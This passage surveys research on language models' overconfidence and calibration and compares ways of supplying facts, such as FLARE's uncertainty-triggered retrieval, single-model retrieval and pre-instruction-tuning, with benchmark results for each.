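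Models may overstate their confidence because they imitate the way people express certainty, an explanation discussed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). How developers test models may add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so guessing is the better strategy. They found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although OpenAI had published some for GPT-4.

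Independent measurements of recent models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them almost impossible to answer, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a given day. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The Brier score also improves with accuracy, so these figures do not measure calibration alone, but Claude Opus 4.6 tended to state too little confidence.

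Gemini 3.1 Pro's results were very different on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert-level questions. It got 46% of the questions right, with a calibration error of 51 percentage points. GPT-5.4 Pro got 44% right with an error of 38 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 36% right with an error of 47 points. This measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more than in ECE. The test is also unusually harsh, because its creators kept questions that earlier models had failed. Models have still improved since its launch, when accuracy was below 10% and calibration errors were above 80 points.

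A lower error on this test may not mean that a model can identify its mistakes. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that o3 had an error of 34 points, far below the older o1's 83. But replacing o3's stated confidence with random numbers gave an error of 36. The model had spread its confidence more evenly, which helps on a test where most answers are wrong, but its confidence had no clear relation to its accuracy. On easy mathematics problems it was underconfident, stating 84% confidence on average when 97% of its answers were right.

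Newer models also differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers at least 90% confidence, averaging 98.5%, but 83% were right. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers at least 90% confidence, averaging 94.5%, and 95% of those were right. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, though not perfectly, since only 65% of the 20 answers it gave 80–89% confidence were right. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so these figures probably overstate the overconfidence.

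Judging a long piece of work seems harder than judging a short answer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes a test on 100 difficult programming tasks. After finishing, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average but succeeded on 35% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and succeeded on 22%, while Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and succeeded on 27%. Estimates for successes and failures overlapped almost completely, so lowering them all by the same amount would not show which programs needed checking.

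Training a model for calibration helps. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a method called CalibSFT reduced expected calibration error from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar tasks and from 0.31 to 0.18 on new ones. The researchers calculated these errors after averaging the model's stated confidence over attempts that reached the same answer. Even after training, the error on new tasks was about as large as the error on familiar tasks had been before training.

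## Whether to look facts up or train them in

When a model cannot supply a fact reliably, developers can let it search for documents or train it further on text that contains the fact. Jiang worked on both approaches.

Retrieval keeps facts where people can update and check them. Akari Asai, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in the doctoral thesis *Beyond Scaling* (2025) that retrieval is more reliable, adaptable and efficient than a language model alone. Asai found that even models with hundreds of billions of parameters had trouble recalling little-known facts (Scallan, *Interview with Akari Asai*, 2026). Asai also helped build OpenScholar, which searches 45 million scientific papers and cites them about as accurately as experts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made up citations 78–90% of the time.

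Training puts the facts in the parameters, so the model can answer without waiting for a search or risking a misleading result. In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (2025), Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, 500 trivia questions. It got 63.6% right on its own and 61.0% with retrieved passages for every question. But on questions from another dataset, SQuAD, retrieved passages raised its accuracy from 17.6% to 31.2%.

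### One model that finds and reads documents

A retrieval system usually has one model that finds documents and another that reads them and writes the answer. Training the first often requires examples of which documents are relevant to which questions. In *Retrieval as Attention*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2022) used a single model for both jobs and trained it only on questions and their answers.

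They started with T5, which is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A Transformer uses a mechanism called attention to score how relevant each token is to every other token. The researchers used these scores to rank documents. The first half of the layers that read T5's input processes the question and the documents separately, so the system can process its whole collection in advance. It then compares the vector *q*ᵢ for each question token with the vector *d*ⱼ for each document token:

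relevance = average over *i* of [maximum over *j* of (*q*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ)].

A document gets a high score if it contains good matches for most of the question's tokens. The rest of the model takes the highest-scoring documents and the question together as input and generates the answer.

T5's attention scores were initially worse at finding documents than BM25, the word-matching formula. The researchers therefore trained the model both to give correct answers and to raise the relevance scores of the documents that received the most attention while it wrote those answers. BM25 supplied the first candidate documents, and the model later found its own.

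On Natural Questions, a standard test, the combined model's top five documents contained the answer for 77.4% of questions, compared with 75.7% for ColBERT-NQ, a strong retriever that, unlike the combined model, was trained with relevance labels. The combined model answered 54.7% of the questions correctly, about the same as a comparable system with separate models (54.4%). Its advantage was clearer on a new subject, biomedicine, where further training on questions raised its retrieval score from 71.1 to 76.9 out of 100. Similar joint training of an older two-model system left its retriever unable to find any relevant documents.

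### Searching while writing

A single search may not be enough for a long answer, because the model may need facts that the question does not mention. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced a method called FLARE that searches again when the model seems unsure of its next sentence. It works with existing models and needs no further training. After an initial search based on the user's question, FLARE repeats these steps:

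1. The model drafts the next sentence without any documents.
2. A program checks the probability of each token in the draft. If every probability is at least *θ*, a threshold chosen in advance, the program keeps the sentence.
3. If any probability is lower, the program turns the draft into a search query. It either removes the tokens whose probability is below a second threshold, *β*, or has another model write a question about each doubtful phrase.
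4. A retriever finds documents for the query, and these replace any earlier documents in the prompt.
5. The model rewrites the sentence using the documents.

Suppose a model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", giving "Pennsylvania" a probability of 0.3 and every other token more than 0.9. The study set *θ* to 0.8 and *β* to 0.4 for three of its four tasks, and with those settings the program starts a search. Searching for the full sentence might return pages about the wrong university, so the program removes "Pennsylvania" from the query or searches for "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" If the results show that Biden attended the University of Delaware, the model can correct the sentence. If it had given "Pennsylvania" a probability of 0.85, the program would have kept the error.

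The researchers tested FLARE with text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, on up to 500 examples from each of four datasets:

- 2WikiMultihopQA has questions that require several facts, such as "Why did the founder of Versus die?"
- StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning, such as "Would a pear sink in water?"
- ASQA has ambiguous questions. For example, "Where do the Philadelphia Eagles play their home games?" could refer to a city, a sports complex or a stadium.
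- WikiAsp asks for summaries that cover given aspects of a subject, such as a school's history and academics.

The other methods searched never, once, every 16 tokens or after every sentence. The last two used the text the model had just written as the query. For 2WikiMultihopQA, the researchers also tried prompts with hand-written examples of how to break a question into smaller ones. The first three columns give the percentage of correct answers, and the last gives an automatic score for factual consistency:

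| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA | ASQA | WikiAsp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 28.2 | 72.9 | 33.8 | 47.1 |
| One search | 39.4 | 68.6 | 40.0 | 52.4 |
| Search every 16 tokens | 43.2 | 71.2 | 39.9 | 51.8 |
| Search after every sentence | 39.0 | 71.0 | 39.9 | 52.6 |
| Smaller questions | 47.8 | – | – | – |
| FLARE | 51.0 | 77.3 | 41.3 | 53.4 |

FLARE did best on all four tasks, but only the gain on 2WikiMultihopQA was large. On StrategyQA, it answered only about ten more of the 229 questions correctly than the model did without search. Most of the improvement on 2WikiMultihopQA came from better queries. When the model ran a search for every sentence, using a draft of the next sentence as the query instead of the previous sentence raised accuracy from 39.0% to 48.8%. Removing low-confidence tokens from the query raised it slightly further.

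Deciding when to search mattered more on StrategyQA, where accuracy fell if the system searched for more than half of the sentences. On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy stopped improving once the system searched for about 60% of them. FLARE brought no significant gain on short conversational replies or on open-ended questions that need long explanations. It also takes more computation than searching once, because the model has to restart after each search.

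### Whether token probabilities show when to search

FLARE assumes that a low token probability often means the model lacks a fact. The paper supports this by citing research on calibration, including Jiang's 2020 study, although that study found that the models it tested were poorly calibrated. The method can still work with a poorly calibrated model, as long as the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. If a model gave all its right answers a confidence of 0.99 and all its wrong ones 0.95, it would be badly overconfident, but a threshold of 0.97 would separate them.

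Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, found that a model's confidence can be useful even when it is poorly calibrated. They had the open model Qwen3-4B answer trivia questions and then judge its own answers, much as in Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) method. Its confidence was poorly calibrated (expected calibration error 0.255) but separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.829). When the system searched only for questions with confidence below 0.1, which were 25% of the total, accuracy rose by 9.1 percentage points. Searching for every question raised it by 17.8 points.

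Poor calibration made the system hard to adjust. Most confidence values were close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%. After further training to improve calibration, the same change raised that share from 2% to 84%. With a threshold of 0.7, the system ran a search for 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the possible gain. The training also improved discrimination, so better calibration does not explain the whole improvement.

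These results do not fully support FLARE, which checks individual tokens instead of asking the model to judge a complete answer. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested FLARE with Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets, its signal barely predicted which questions the model could answer without documents (AUROC 0.51 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance). A simpler measure, the average uncertainty over all tokens in an answer, scored 0.62 to 0.74.

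FLARE was more accurate on only two of the six datasets than a system that always searched once. On HotpotQA, which requires several facts per question, FLARE averaged about four searches and got 37.2% right, compared with 41.0% for one search. On trivia questions it scored 64.8% with 1.39 searches per question, while using average uncertainty to decide when to search scored 65.0% with 0.30. FLARE was designed for longer answers, and settings chosen for GPT-3.5 may not suit Llama, so these tests may understate what FLARE can do.

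Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with other models in *QuCo-RAG*. They tested FLARE on two sets of questions with three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model with public training data, and FLARE scored lower than a single search in all six comparisons. They also gave an example of the problem with a related method, DRAGIN. It measured high uncertainty for "II", which the model had copied from the question, but low uncertainty for the wrong name the model gave for a film's director. Methods that search when the model is uncertain miss confident mistakes like this and can search unnecessarily because of harmless tokens.

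Min and colleagues decided when to search by checking the model's training text rather than relying on the model's own confidence. Their system searches if the names in the question are rare in that text, or if a drafted sentence links two names that never appear near each other there. With the largest OLMo-2 model, this scored 46.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 37.4% for a single search and 32.0% for FLARE. The method can still miss errors, because two names can appear together in text that doesn't support the drafted claim.

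A model's stated confidence can also be unreliable after a search. *NOVA* (2026) reports average calibration errors above 0.4 for four models that had received retrieved passages. A system that uses stated confidence to decide whether it has found enough evidence may stop searching too soon.

### Training on questions before documents

The alternative is to train a model on new documents so that it can answer questions without looking them up. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, using the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. The documents were the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about 2023, and the models had not learned most of the facts in them. The test covered 256 articles about films, and another 1,720 film articles were available for training. Language models wrote roughly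 five question-and-answer pairs for each article.

Ordinary training could make the models predict the test articles almost perfectly. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which for a text of *n* tokens is

exp[−(1/*n*) × Σ log P(token | preceding text)].

A perplexity of 1 means the model gives every correct next token a probability of 1. The smaller model came close to this but answered only 27.6% of the questions about the articles. Zhu and colleagues had found a similar problem with passages that GPT-2 had memorised.

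One reason may be that documents and questions present facts differently. The article on *Oppenheimer* mentions in the middle of a paragraph that "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame", without repeating the film's title. To answer "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?", the model must have connected that sentence with the film during training.

The standard method trains a model on documents first and questions afterwards. Jiang and colleagues reversed the order in a method they called pre-instruction-tuning. They trained the models on questions about the other films together with the matching articles, and only then on the test articles. An improved version began with a stage of questions alone. None of the training questions were about the test articles. The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

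| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| Test articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All articles, then questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Articles and questions mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Pre-instruction-tuning | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| Improved version | 48.1% | – |
| Original model with the article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 17.8% for the improved version over the standard method. The figure is in percentage points, from 30.3% to 48.1%, which is a relative gain of about 59%. The gain over mixing all the material together was 8.7 points.

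Further experiments suggest that order matters. In one version of the training, accuracy was 38.2% when the questions came before their articles and 27.2% when they came after. When the researchers alternated questions and articles throughout, the difference was only 2.7 points. They also tested whether the standard method did badly because the models forgot the test articles during the question stage, but including those articles in that stage did not help (accuracy was 30.2%). Giving extra weight to the words in an article that answered questions did not help either.

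The benefit carried over to other material. After training on questions about subjects other than film, the 7B model got 36.9% of the film questions right, compared with 23.6% for the standard method. It also did better on 93 similar questions that people had asked on Google, though the improvement was smaller, from 21.5% to 29.0%.

Supplying the article still worked much better than any of these training methods. That comparison is biased towards retrieval, because a real search may not find the right article. If the 7B model gets 72.2% right when the search succeeds and 9.5% when it fails, the search would have to succeed for about 62% of the questions to match the improved version's 48.1%. For the 70B model, it would have to succeed for about 75% to match pre-instruction-tuning. Many of the questions name the film, so a retriever could probably succeed more often than that.

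Training on new documents can also damage what a model already knows. In the Llama 2 experiments, settings that helped the model learn the new articles tended to lower its accuracy on older questions. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) found similar damage when researchers trained models on instructions and responses. A lighter form of training that left models relying on their earlier knowledge produced better answers than full training on 326 times as many examples.

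### Models that search for themselves

Developers can also train a model to search. The FLARE paper included an early attempt at this behaviour, in which the researchers only prompted the model to write its own search commands. The model wrote too few, so they raised the probability of the opening bracket that began each command. This version got 42.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA, well below the 51.0% of the version that checked token probabilities.

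Later researchers trained models to look facts up. Asai's Self-RAG learned when to search and how to assess its own answers. DR Tulu, a more recent model Asai helped develop, learned through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It runs a series of searches and writes a report with citations. Scallan quotes Asai as saying that DR Tulu matches or exceeds commercial systems such as OpenAI Deep Research, although it has only 8 billion parameters. Such a model needs to store fewer facts because it is trained to find them.

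Models with search tools search even when searching cannot help. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which had no definite answer. Some of these were about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others were ambiguous, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", where Georgia could mean the country or the American state.

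Allowing up to ten searches raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But the models correctly declined to give a definite answer to 47.7% of the unanswerable questions, down from 54.7%. Much of this drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by only about 2.5 points on average. Search also doubled the average computation used per correct response.

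OpenAI's o4-mini improved most with its first search and stopped improving after about seven. It also became less likely to recognise unanswerable questions as the limit on searches rose. Search results can confuse a model on answerable questions too. Min and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-chat did worse on questions requiring several facts when they used OpenAI's built-in web search than when they answered from memory.

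The strongest models in Calderon and colleagues' study already stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts tested, so training them on such facts again would probably add little. But models still need new information to answer questions about private documents or events after their training.

Searching a text can help a model even if the model was trained on it. Min and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fang and colleagues in which models searched their own training data while answering. This helped as much as using five times as much computation in the original training.
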